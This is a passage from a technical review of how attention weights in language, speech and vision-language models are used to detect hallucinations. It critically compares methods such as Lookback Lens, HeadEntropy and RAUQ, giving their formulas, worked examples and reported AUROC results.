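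A related idea has had discouraging results in machine translation. Many translation models have separate attention weights that cover only the source sentence. These always sum to 1, so researchers studied how the attention was distributed rather than how much there was. *Confidence through Attention* (Rikters and Fishel, 2017) turned this distribution into a confidence score that penalised scattered attention, neglected source words and overused ones. When human judges preferred one of two translations, the score ranked the same one higher about 54 per cent of the time from English into Latvian and 42 per cent of the time from Latvian into English. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested transformers on six language pairs. The average spread of attention correlated with human ratings at 0.09 to 0.38, compared with 0.21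 to 0.65 for the translation's log-probability. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) used 3,415 German–English translations labelled by professional translators. Nearly all the translations with attention concentrated on the end-of-sentence token were correct, although earlier researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that a model was ignoring the source. Counting the source words that received little attention was a better way to detect hallucinations, but log-probability caught almost all of the same ones.

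### Lookback Lens

Most current language models place the source and their own output in a single sequence, so the amount of attention that goes to the source can vary. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured this with a lookback ratio for each head. If the context has $N$ tokens and the model has generated $n$ tokens so far, the head's attention weights at the latest position $i = N + n$ give

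$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{i,j}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+n} a_{i,j}, \qquad \text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

A high ratio means the head attends more to the context. In the last row of the earlier four-token example, the context is the start token and "Obama", with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The new tokens are "born" and "in", with weights of 0.2 each. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ratio is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, but most of the context's weight is on the start token, which has no content.

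Because the formula uses averages, the ratio differs from the share of attention that the context receives. Suppose a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a 900-token article and 10 per cent to 20 generated tokens. The average per token is 0.001 for the article and 0.005 for the generated text, so the ratio is about 0.17. The first generated token has no earlier generated tokens to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), which describes the ratio in a study of monitoring, sets the second average to zero for that token. Every head then has a ratio of 1, so the measure provides no information about one-token answers.

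Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. Their main model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, has 1,024 heads. It summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions, each with three documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked phrases that the supplied text did not support, whether or not they were true. Human checkers agreed with it on 97 per cent of a sample of summaries and 94 per cent of a sample of answers. About half of the summaries and two-thirds of the answers had no unsupported phrases.

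The researchers tested the classifier in two ways. In the easier test, it received stretches that GPT-4o had already marked as supported or unsupported. In the harder one, it received every run of eight tokens and had to flag those that overlapped with an unsupported phrase. The AUROCs below compare it with a probe on the model's internal vectors at layer 28:

| Trained on | Tested on | Marked stretches: lookback | Marked stretches: vectors | Eight tokens: lookback | Eight tokens: vectors |
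|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

On stretches of text already marked as supported or unsupported, the lookback ratios did about as well as the internal vectors and transferred well between tasks. But this test is somewhat artificial, since the boundaries of an unsupported phrase aren't available to a detector in use. The supported stretches were also often whole answers, while the unsupported ones were phrases within answers, so length and position may have helped the classifier. On runs of eight tokens, the lookback classifier still transferred better than the probe on internal vectors, but its AUROC was a modest 0.66.

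The classifier also transferred only partly to a larger model. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has 1,600 heads, so the researchers fitted a linear mapping from its ratios to those of the smaller model. A classifier trained on the smaller model's answers to questions scored 0.81 on the larger model's marked stretches for the same task, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the larger model itself.

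The classifier's coefficients show that a higher lookback ratio went with supported text for some heads and with unsupported text for others. Less attention to the source is therefore a warning sign only in some heads, and the classifier needs labelled examples to learn which ones. On transfer between tasks, using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave AUROCs of about 0.75, and using the 100 most negative gave 0.73 to 0.74. Using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign gave 0.81 to 0.83. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with positive coefficients tie the text to the source, while those with negative coefficients keep the output consistent with itself.

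The researchers also used the classifier to choose between possible continuations. The model sampled eight versions of the next eight tokens, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this until the text was complete. The share of news summaries without unsupported statements rose from 49 to 59 per cent. Using the probes on internal vectors to choose gave no improvement on this task, so having eight versions to choose from does not by itself explain the gain. The score is therefore useful for selecting text, but the method never changes the attention weights, so the result does not show that low attention to the source caused the unsupported statements.

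### Errors against the input and errors against world knowledge

A detector of unsupported statements may be poor at finding other kinds of error. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested this in *The Map of Misbelief* by separating intrinsic errors, which conflict with the input, from extrinsic errors, which conflict with world knowledge. If a passage gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but counts as an intrinsic error.

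They tested six open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. For errors against world knowledge, they used questions based on Wikipedia and requests for information about things that don't exist. For errors against the input, they used questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer, passages that contradict well-known facts, and passages that contradict themselves.

Their detectors were variants of Vazhentsev and colleagues' RAUQ method, which combines token probabilities with attention to the preceding token. One variant replaced that attention weight with the average weight on all input tokens. The researchers compared the variants with several other measures, including semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of disagreement between repeated answers.

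Semantic entropy did best on errors against world knowledge. When a model lacks a fact, its guesses tend to vary. On errors against the input, semantic entropy did poorly and the attention variants did best. These are the AUROCs for Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
| Perplexity, based on token probabilities alone | 0.50 |
| RAUQ, with attention to the preceding token | 0.71 |
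| RAUQ, with average attention to the input | 0.72 |
| RAUQ, with average attention to all earlier tokens | 0.72 |

Hajji and colleagues infer that contradictory passages lead a model to give similar answers each time, which would explain why semantic entropy misses the errors. The differences in score were much smaller on all the datasets together. Semantic entropy scored 0.75 to 0.80 across the six models, and a variant that averaged attention over all earlier tokens and all heads scored 0.77 to 0.80.

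The results are good evidence that the two kinds of error need different detectors, but weaker evidence that attention to the input is what matters. The variant in the last row of the table averages a head's weights over all earlier tokens. Because those weights sum to 1, the average depends almost entirely on how many tokens there are, and hardly at all on where the attention goes. Yet this variant scored the same as the one that averaged attention over the input. The attention term is also tiny in both variants. With a 200-token passage, the average weight on the input cannot exceed 1/200, or 0.005, and the formula adds at most this much to a confidence score that otherwise depends on token probabilities. Most of the advantage over perplexity therefore probably comes from another feature of the formula. The researchers also tuned the formula's main setting on the benchmarks they used to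 test it, which may have inflated the scores of all the RAUQ variants.

Comparisons across datasets can also make a detector look better than it is. Mistral-7B had higher uncertainty scores on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and higher still on questions about things that do not exist. Hajji and colleagues acknowledge that the signal was less distinct within the set of unanswerable questions. A detector can therefore identify a difficult kind of question without distinguishing right from wrong answers to those questions.

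### Larger detectors and speech

Other researchers have trained more complex detectors on attention. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), Artem Shelmanov and colleagues at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and other institutions trained small transformers they call uncertainty heads. These read a language model's attention maps and its scores for possible next tokens, then rate each claim in the text. Another language model supplied the training labels. According to MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), the heads did 5 per cent better than the next-best method on familiar kinds of text, and 9 to 13 per cent better than other systems in German, Chinese and Russian, despite being trained only on English. Shelmanov's explanation is that detectors based on internal vectors tend to memorise which topics a model handles well, while attention generalises better. But because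 the heads also use token scores, these results don't show how much attention contributes.

In speech models, the source is a recording. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, adapted the lookback ratio to two speech models by comparing total attention to the audio with total attention to the generated text. They used it to look for fluent passages with no basis in the recording. Because these passages were rare, they reported the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores about the share of outputs that contain such passages.

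On recordings similar to the training data, where about 3 per cent of transcripts were bad, the ratio scored 0.67 for Voxtral-3B and 0.56 for Qwen-2-Audio, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the best measures of predictive uncertainty. This advantage disappeared on noisy telephone calls. For Qwen-2-Audio, the ratio scored 0.60 and perplexity scored 0.69, and the attention-based detector flagged 67 per cent of transcripts when only 21 per cent were bad. Detectors that combined the ratio with other attention measures and were trained on transcription were of little use for translation, scoring 0.15 and 0.08 where guessing would score about 0.05. Only about a fifth of the 50 most informative heads for the ratio were the same in both tasks.

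In one of the researchers' examples, a head's attention normally moved along the recording as the transcript grew, but during an invented passage it returned to the opening moments of the audio. This doesn't fit the idea that models invent when they turn from the source to their own words, because the head was still attending to the source, though to the wrong part of it.

### Unsupported statements despite attention to the source

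Some translation errors show a similar pattern. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) reanalysed the translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. When a translation was unrelated to its source, the same source token tended to receive the most attention at every step. In correct translations, the token receiving the most attention changed between steps. A detector based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.96 for wholly unrelated translations but only 0.67 for those that kept some of the source's content.

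Unfaithful summaries were even harder to detect. The researchers used a measure of how concentrated the attention was to classify 1,116 summaries as faithful or unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was about 57 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A model trained to check statements against documents reached 70 to 74 per cent. The 57 per cent is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same summaries.

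Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a model can attend to the right sentence and still misreport it. For example, it might read that a company expects to cut 200 jobs and write that the company has cut them. The model would have attended to every relevant word, so no measure of attention to the source would reliably catch the error. For audio models, *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) instead tests whether the part of the recording that receives attention supports the generated text.

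### Why little attention to the source need not mean uncertainty

Low attention to the source may also be harmless, and even when it accompanies an unsupported statement, the model's uncertainty about that statement may be low.

One reason is that earlier layers may have already moved information from the source into the vectors of new tokens. In the four-token example, the head at "in" gives a weight of 0.2 to "born". If the vector at "born" already contains information about "Obama", the head receives some of the source's content through "born", but the lookback ratio counts this weight as attention to new text. Factual recall seems to work similarly. Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches the last token before the upper layers extract the answer.

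In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) accounted for such indirect routes by estimating how much each source token contributes to the output through all the layers. On the translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected, this measure detected those fully unrelated to the source with an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.94 for log-probability. For all hallucinations together, the figures were 0.85 and 0.83. The measure thus improved on log-probability most when the model had made almost no use of the source.

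The model may also have learned the answer in training. Suppose it summarises an article that gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu. It could write "Honolulu" confidently from memory, with little attention to the article, and the article would support the statement. If the article wrongly gave Chicago, the model could write "Honolulu" in the same way, but the statement would be unsupported. In both cases, low attention would reflect reliance on memory, not uncertainty, and would not show whether the article supported the statement.

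Many words depend little on the source. After "the President of the United", the preceding words alone make "States" nearly certain. Rikters and Fishel found that a good translation could get a low score on their measure because some function words and word fragments had no clear counterpart in the source. Lookback Lens may have a similar problem, since it averages over every token in a stretch, including grammatical ones. A phrase such as "and that this was one of the most" contains almost nothing that a source could support or contradict, so a low lookback ratio there would be weak evidence of either invention or uncertainty.

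## How widely a head spreads its attention

To measure attention to a subject or a source, researchers must decide in advance which tokens belong to it. A simpler approach is to measure how widely a head spreads its attention, regardless of which tokens receive it. The usual reasoning is that a model attends to a few informative tokens when it has the relevant knowledge, and has no particular token to attend to when it doesn't.

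### Three measures of spread

Attention entropy applies the formula for predictive uncertainty to a head's attention weights. It describes how many tokens the head draws on, not how probable the possible answers are, so a high value does not by itself mean that the model is uncertain. For one row of weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$, researchers mostly use three measures:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j, \qquad H_2 = -\ln \sum_j a_j^2, \qquad D = \ln n - H.$$

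$H$ is the Shannon entropy, and $H_2$ is the 2-Rényi entropy, in which large weights count for more. $D$ is the divergence from uniform attention, which is 0 when every token has the same weight. Wider attention raises $H$ and $H_2$ but lowers $D$.

The last row of the four-token example has weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Its Shannon entropy is 0.35 + 0.23 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 1.22. The squared weights add up to 0.34, so $H_2$ is about 1.08. The largest possible entropy for four tokens is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so $D$ is about 0.17.

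Dropping the start token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. $D$ falls to 0.04, so the row looks almost even. $H$ also falls, from 1.22 to 1.05, because three tokens allow a maximum of only 1.10. As a share of the maximum, the row's entropy rises from 88 to 96 per cent. The fall in $H$ alone would suggest narrower attention, so raw entropies are a poor way to compare rows of different lengths.

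The choice between Shannon entropy ($H$) and 2-Rényi entropy ($H_2$) can also affect how heads are ranked. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, sampled random distributions over 8, 16 and 24 options and found that $H$ and $H_2$ ranked them in much the same order. But a strong attention sink can make the two rankings differ. Suppose one head gives 0.7 of its attention to the start token and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 300 tokens, while a second head spreads all of its attention evenly over four tokens. The first head has the higher Shannon entropy, 2.32 against 1.39, but the lower 2-Rényi entropy, 0.71 against 1.39.

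### Average spread as a predictor of errors

Ostmeier and colleagues built a detector called HeadEntropy from $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$, which rises with $H_2$ but never reaches 1. They average this quantity over a section of text, such as the answer, and then over all heads. They decided in advance to treat a higher average as a sign of error, and the method needs no training.

They tested it on five models and five datasets, which covered trivia, questions about several passages, medical multiple choice, fact checking and mathematics. HeadEntropy had an average AUROC of 0.74. The best of the other untrained methods, which also used attention, scored 0.69. The average hides large differences between models:

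| Model | Attention spread | Next-token entropy | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Llama was the only model that answered without first writing out its reasoning. Ostmeier and colleagues leave open why its result was poor, but part of the reason may be how they handled long outputs. They capped outputs at 768 tokens and removed the truncated ones from the training data but not from the test data. An output cut off mid-reasoning usually contains no answer and so counts as wrong. On the medical questions, Qwen3-8B reasoned for 505 tokens on average and got 39 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for Llama, so some of Qwen's errors were probably unfinished outputs. Such errors may be easy to detect,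 partly because entropy tends to grow with length, but they are weak evidence of the model's knowledge.

The researchers also trained a sparse probe, a logistic regression that can ignore most heads. On new questions from its training dataset, it averaged 0.87, the same as a probe on the model's internal vectors and better than a Lookback Lens probe at 0.82. On other datasets its average fell to about 0.74, no better than the untrained average. The paper reports the internal-vector probe's transfer score as 0.74 in one place and 0.62 in another, so it is unclear whether attention spread transfers better.

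The trained probe did much better on Llama than the plain average, scoring 0.88 on trivia, 0.86 on the multi-passage questions and 0.74 on the medical ones. How widely individual Llama heads spread their attention was therefore informative, but averaging across heads lost most of that information. The most likely reason is that wide attention went with errors in some heads and correct answers in others, as with the mixed coefficients in Lookback Lens. Irrelevant heads could also have diluted the average. Under either explanation, wide attention is not a general sign of error.

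### Whether training would change a wide pattern

Ostmeier and colleagues offer a theory of why wide attention should predict errors. They suggest that correct answers rely on associations that training has reinforced, and that more training would barely change the attention patterns behind those associations. If a pattern would still change a lot, an answer that relies on it is less likely to have a basis in the training data.

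To measure how easily a pattern changes, they use the softmax Jacobian, a table of how much each attention weight responds to a small change in each score:

$$J_{jk} = \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = \begin{cases} a_j(1-a_j) & \text{if } j = k,\\ -a_j a_k & \text{if } j \neq k. \end{cases}$$

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is

$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_j a_j(1-a_j) = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2}.$$

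HeadEntropy averages this quantity, which is 0.66 for the example row. It depends only on $H_2$, so wider attention in this sense always means a larger trace.

However, the trace is only one way to summarise the table. Another is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and it does not keep rising as attention spreads:

| Attention pattern | 2-Rényi entropy | Trace | Frobenius norm |
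|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even over 2 tokens | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The example row | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Even over 1,000 tokens | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

An earlier version of the derivation wrongly equated 2-Rényi entropy with the Frobenius norm. The revised version uses the trace instead. The trace adds up how much each weight responds to its own score, and a thousand tiny responses can add up to almost 1. The Frobenius norm reflects how far the whole row of weights moves, in Euclidean distance, when all the scores change slightly at random. By that measure, attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens is very stable.

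Neither quantity is quite what the theory needs, which is how far an actual training step would move the pattern. That also depends on the gradient, the signal that tells training which way to adjust the model. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which the training loss $L$ changes as the weight $a_j$ increases. The gradient for that token's score is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_m a_m g_m\Big).$$

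If all the tokens pass on similar content, the $g_j$ are nearly equal and the bracket is close to zero. If the model already predicts the next token correctly with near certainty, every $g_j$ is close to zero. In both cases the gradient is too small for training to change the pattern much, however wide it is. A head that usefully averages over a whole passage could be fully trained and still have a trace close to 1. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the gradient that reaches each head.

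They tested whether learning narrows attention, using five checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers and recorded the trace and the probability of each answer. Between checkpoints, they ranked the questions by how much probability their answers gained. They labelled the top tenth learned and the bottom tenth unlearned, and used the rest as a control group. The trace fell by 0.0035 more for the learned questions than for the control group. This difference was small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was statistically clear and appeared between every pair of successive checkpoints. The unlearned questions behaved much like the control group.

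This is decent evidence that attention narrows slightly as a model learns an answer, but it doesn't show that further training would change wide patterns the most. A more direct test would use the same checkpoints to check whether the heads with the largest trace at one checkpoint change their attention most by the next.

### Divergence from uniform attention

For each head, van Dijk's probe uses $D$ averaged over the answer's tokens. Van Dijk tested it on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, always on the dataset that had supplied its training examples:

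| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA (several passages) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These AUROCs are good evidence that attention spread predicts errors on familiar kinds of question. They are weaker evidence about missing knowledge, because van Dijk's hypothesis also links confident errors to narrow attention on misleading tokens, so it fits almost any pattern.

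Van Dijk found that wrong answers tended to have higher divergence, meaning narrower attention, especially in the most extreme values within each answer. HeadEntropy assumes the opposite, that wrong answers come with wider attention. The two may be compatible, because HeadEntropy uses an average and van Dijk's finding is mostly about extremes. They also come from different models, and $D$ contains $\ln n$, which grows with the length of the text. But together they rule out simply reading wide attention as uncertainty and narrow attention as knowledge.

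The probe's coefficients don't identify particular "uncertainty heads" either. On trivia with Llama, removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads evidently carry overlapping information. No head was selected on all four datasets.

Van Dijk also concludes that the signal is concentrated on factual words, especially names, but the evidence about names is very weak. In a sample of 1,445 generated words, names made up 73 per cent of the top 1 per cent by divergence and 67 per cent of the whole sample. The top 1 per cent contains only about 15 words, so 11 were names, where chance would give ten.

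In another test on trivia, van Dijk measured divergence over different parts of the text. It gave an AUROC of 0.87 over the answer alone and 0.77 over the prompt alone, before the model had generated any tokens. Van Dijk suggests that ambiguous prompts may explain part of the signal from the prompt.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects kinds of question the model often gets wrong, such as those about exact years or obscure people. A score based only on the prompt is also the same for every answer to it. If a model answers "Honolulu" on one attempt and "Chicago" on the next, the score cannot show which is wrong.

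### Strong results from the first layer

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested plain attention entropy, averaged over heads and without training, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Aiersilan gave the models true and false answers from four benchmarks, rather than having them write their own, and measured the entropy at the last answer token in the first, middle and last layers.

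On HaluEval-QA, which supplies a relevant passage with each question, false answers had higher entropy in the first layer, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94. On the three benchmarks without a passage, the best of the three layers gave AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.77. Probes on the models' internal vectors scored at least 0.90 on all four benchmarks.

Aiersilan explains the HaluEval result by saying attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. This is doubtful for the first layer, because no earlier attention block has combined information from different tokens, so the attention weights at the last answer token depend only on which tokens the text contains and where they are. These weights can reflect repeated words or the length of the answer, but hardly whether the passage supports it. The benchmark also supplied the answers, so the result doesn't show how uncertain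 a model is when it writes its own.

### Spread over an image

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, divide an image into small patches and process them much like tokens. Wide attention has a more natural interpretation here, because a real object usually occupies a particular part of the image. If a model writes "wristwatch" while attending to patches all over a photograph, there may be no wristwatch in it. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that attention over the patches mostly had low entropy for words naming real objects and higher entropy for words naming invented ones.

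Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, turned the idea into a detector. For each object word, they average the attention over heads, keep the tenth of patches with the most attention and group neighbouring patches into regions. They discard very small regions as likely attention sinks. The score for a layer is

$$\text{dispersion} = (1-m)\,\hat H,$$

where $m$ is the attention in the remaining regions and $\hat H$ is the entropy of the attention outside the top tenth, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier that used the scores from all layers had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for object words in the descriptions that three models wrote of photographs. For LLaVA-1.5, the model with the lowest of these scores, no single group of layers did better than 0.72, so the detector needs information from many depths. Nguyen and colleagues also tested LLaVA on yes-or-no questions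 about whether an object was present. There a detector that combined dispersion with a measure of how closely words matched patches scored only 0.75.

Entropy over patches doesn't account for what the patches show. If a head spreads its attention evenly over four patches, the entropy is 1.39 whether all four show dogs or they show a dog, a sofa, a table and the floor. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*. They use a separate vision model to label the image's contents, add up the attention for each kind of content, and compute the entropy over these totals. Attention spread over four patches of dog then has an entropy of 0, however far apart the dogs are.

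Their detector scales this entropy to between 0 and 1, subtracts it from 1, and multiplies the result by the total attention to the image. It scored 0.766 and 0.757 on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.749 and 0.747 for VAR, an earlier detector based on attention in the middle layers. The improvement is small, and entropy may not account for all of it because the detector also uses the amount of attention.

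Song and colleagues also changed the attention while the model was writing. They raised the scores of image patches, mostly those with strong scores across heads, and especially in heads with high entropy. In the smaller LLaVA model, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 47.9 to 24.2 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1 to 68.2 per cent. A slightly stronger setting cut these shares to 2.6 and 37.8 per cent, so the model was avoiding errors largely by mentioning fewer objects. The experiment shows that changing attention to the image affects the output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of spread, because raising the patches' scores also increases the total attention to the image.

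The wording of a prompt can change attention spread even when the image and question stay the same. Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured attention entropy just before LLaVA-1.5 answered yes-or-no questions about images. Adding a prompt that told the model to describe only what was visible lowered the entropy in four middle layers by 17 to 23 per cent. They intended this prompt as a neutral control, although its instruction means it was not really neutral. A prompt that told the model to check whether it could see the object changed the entropy by less than 5 per cent in three of those layers.

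Entropy before generation was also a poor predictor of errors in open-ended descriptions, with an AUROC of 0.44. Entropy averaged during generation did somewhat better, at 0.63. Huang and colleagues had more success using entropy to predict whether the checking prompt would change LLaVA's answer, but the results varied by layer and sample. Layer 30 looked best in a pilot with 100 questions, with an AUROC of 0.68. With 489 questions, its AUROC was 0.30 and the relationship was reversed, so a small pilot may get even the direction wrong.

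## Attention to the preceding token

Measures of spread use every weight in an attention row, but some detectors use only the weight on the newest token in the text, on the theory that this weight changes when a model starts to make something up. Researchers disagree about whether it rises or falls.

### LLM-Check's Attention Score

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, used the diagonal of a head's attention table, which holds the weight that each token gives to itself. For a text of $n$ tokens, prompt included, they average the logarithms:

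$$\text{Attention Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln a_{i,i}.$$

They then combine the scores of all the heads in a layer. In the four-token example, the diagonal weights are 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Their logarithms are 0, −1.20, −2.30 and −1.61, and the score is the mean of these, about −1.28.

The causal mask puts zeros above the diagonal, so the determinant of the table is the product of its diagonal entries, here 0.006. The Attention Score is the logarithm of that determinant divided by the number of tokens. Computing it takes very little compute, but the formula doesn't show why the score should track errors. The score also ignores every weight off the diagonal. If the head in the example moved the 0.5 weight on the start token to "Obama", it would draw mostly on the name instead of on a token with no content, and the score would still be −1.28.

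Sriramanan and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B over 334 finished responses, half of which contained some kind of hallucination, from wrong names to unverifiable claims. The Attention Score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.53 for perplexity. However, the 0.72 is from the best of the model's 32 layers, chosen on the same responses, and results varied widely between layers. On summaries by five models, its AUROC was 0.54 to 0.64.

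The Attention Score mostly did worse in later tests. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), it scored AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.67 on six question sets with Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe trained on other attention features reached at least 0.78 on each. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.74 for it on five datasets with a smaller Llama model, below those of a probe based on attention sinks.

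Studies also disagree on whether high or low scores signal an error. Sriramanan and colleagues found higher scores for false text. In their example article about a dinosaur documentary, the invented title "The Song of Big Al" averaged −5.42 and the real title, "The Ballad of Big Al", averaged −5.85. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) also links hallucinations to higher scores. But *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats high weights on the diagonal as a sign of coherent reasoning and low weights as a possible sign of hallucination.

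### Which token is the preceding one

Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the diagonal weights as attention to the preceding token, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues describe them as a token's attention to itself. Both descriptions can be correct, because the first group labels a row by the token being predicted and the second by the current input token.

The model predicts each token at the position of the token before it, which is the newest one it has. In the four-token example, it predicts "in" at the position of "born", so the attention to the preceding token during that step is the 0.1 that "born" gives to itself. The model computes the 0.2 that "in" gives to "born" one step later, when "in" is already in the text, although that weight looks like a better match for "attention to the preceding token".

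The code in LM-Polygraph confirms this. The library of uncertainty measures includes RAUQ, the detector that Vazhentsev and colleagues built on this weight. In *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs*, the row stored for each answer token holds the weights from the step that predicted it. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* then takes the entry one place to the left of the diagonal. The two shifts cancel out, so RAUQ uses the same self-attention weights as the Attention Score, restricted to the answer.

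With this indexing, the model computes the weight before it chooses the next token. Like a score based only on the prompt, the weight may therefore indicate a difficult point in the sentence, but it can't show that the model then chose the wrong word.

### How RAUQ works

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) came from an observation about Llama-3.1-8B. Vazhentsev and colleagues asked the model what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model said a falcon. One head in layer 29 attended fairly strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the attention weight dropped sharply. Most other heads gave the preceding token little attention throughout.

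The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the whole answer. It needs no labels for this.
2. It gives each token a confidence $c_i$ that combines the token's probability $p_i$ with the confidence of the token before it. If $a_i$ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, then

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}.$$

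3. It averages $-\ln c_i$ over the $N$ tokens of the answer, which gives one uncertainty score per layer.
4. It takes the highest score among the middle layers, which for Llama-3.1-8B are layers 10 to 22.

Step 2 is recursive because errors can build on each other. A model that is uncertain about a wrong word may continue from it with high confidence. Carrying the earlier uncertainty forward prevents the later tokens from masking it. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the token's own probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 0.2 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

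Suppose a model answers "born in Chicago", with these invented probabilities and weights:

| Token | Probability | Attention to preceding token | Confidence | $-\ln c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.592 | 0.52 |
| Chicago | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.592 = 0.147 | 1.91 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.85. If the weight at "Chicago" had stayed at 0.6, the score would have been 0.53. In another layer, the selected head might have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, for a score of 0.69. If these were the only two layers, the final uncertainty would be the larger score, 0.85.

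The head with the highest average attention to the preceding token isn't necessarily the one that reacts most to errors, although Vazhentsev and colleagues expect the two to coincide. They checked by using 100 validation examples per task to find the best head in each layer, which gave an average PRR of 0.394, against 0.395 for the automatic choice. The automatic choice is also fairly stable, since the head selected most often was the same for translation as for conversational questions in 11 of the 13 middle layers. But any heads that consistently attend to the preceding token would show this stability, so it isn't evidence that they respond to uncertainty.

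### Test results

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine models, with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and twelve datasets: seven for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation. On the four main models, which have 7 to 10 billion parameters, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.384. The next best method was perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, at 0.357. Their AUROC scores were nearly equal, at 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

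RAUQ's practical advantages are clearer. It adds less than 1 per cent to the running time, while semantic entropy, which needs several answers to each question, adds about 450 per cent and had a lower AUROC (0.640). RAUQ also needs no labelled answers. On ten datasets, a Lookback Lens probe, which does need them, averaged a PRR of 0.495 when trained on the target dataset and 0.166 when trained only on the other datasets, compared with RAUQ's 0.432.

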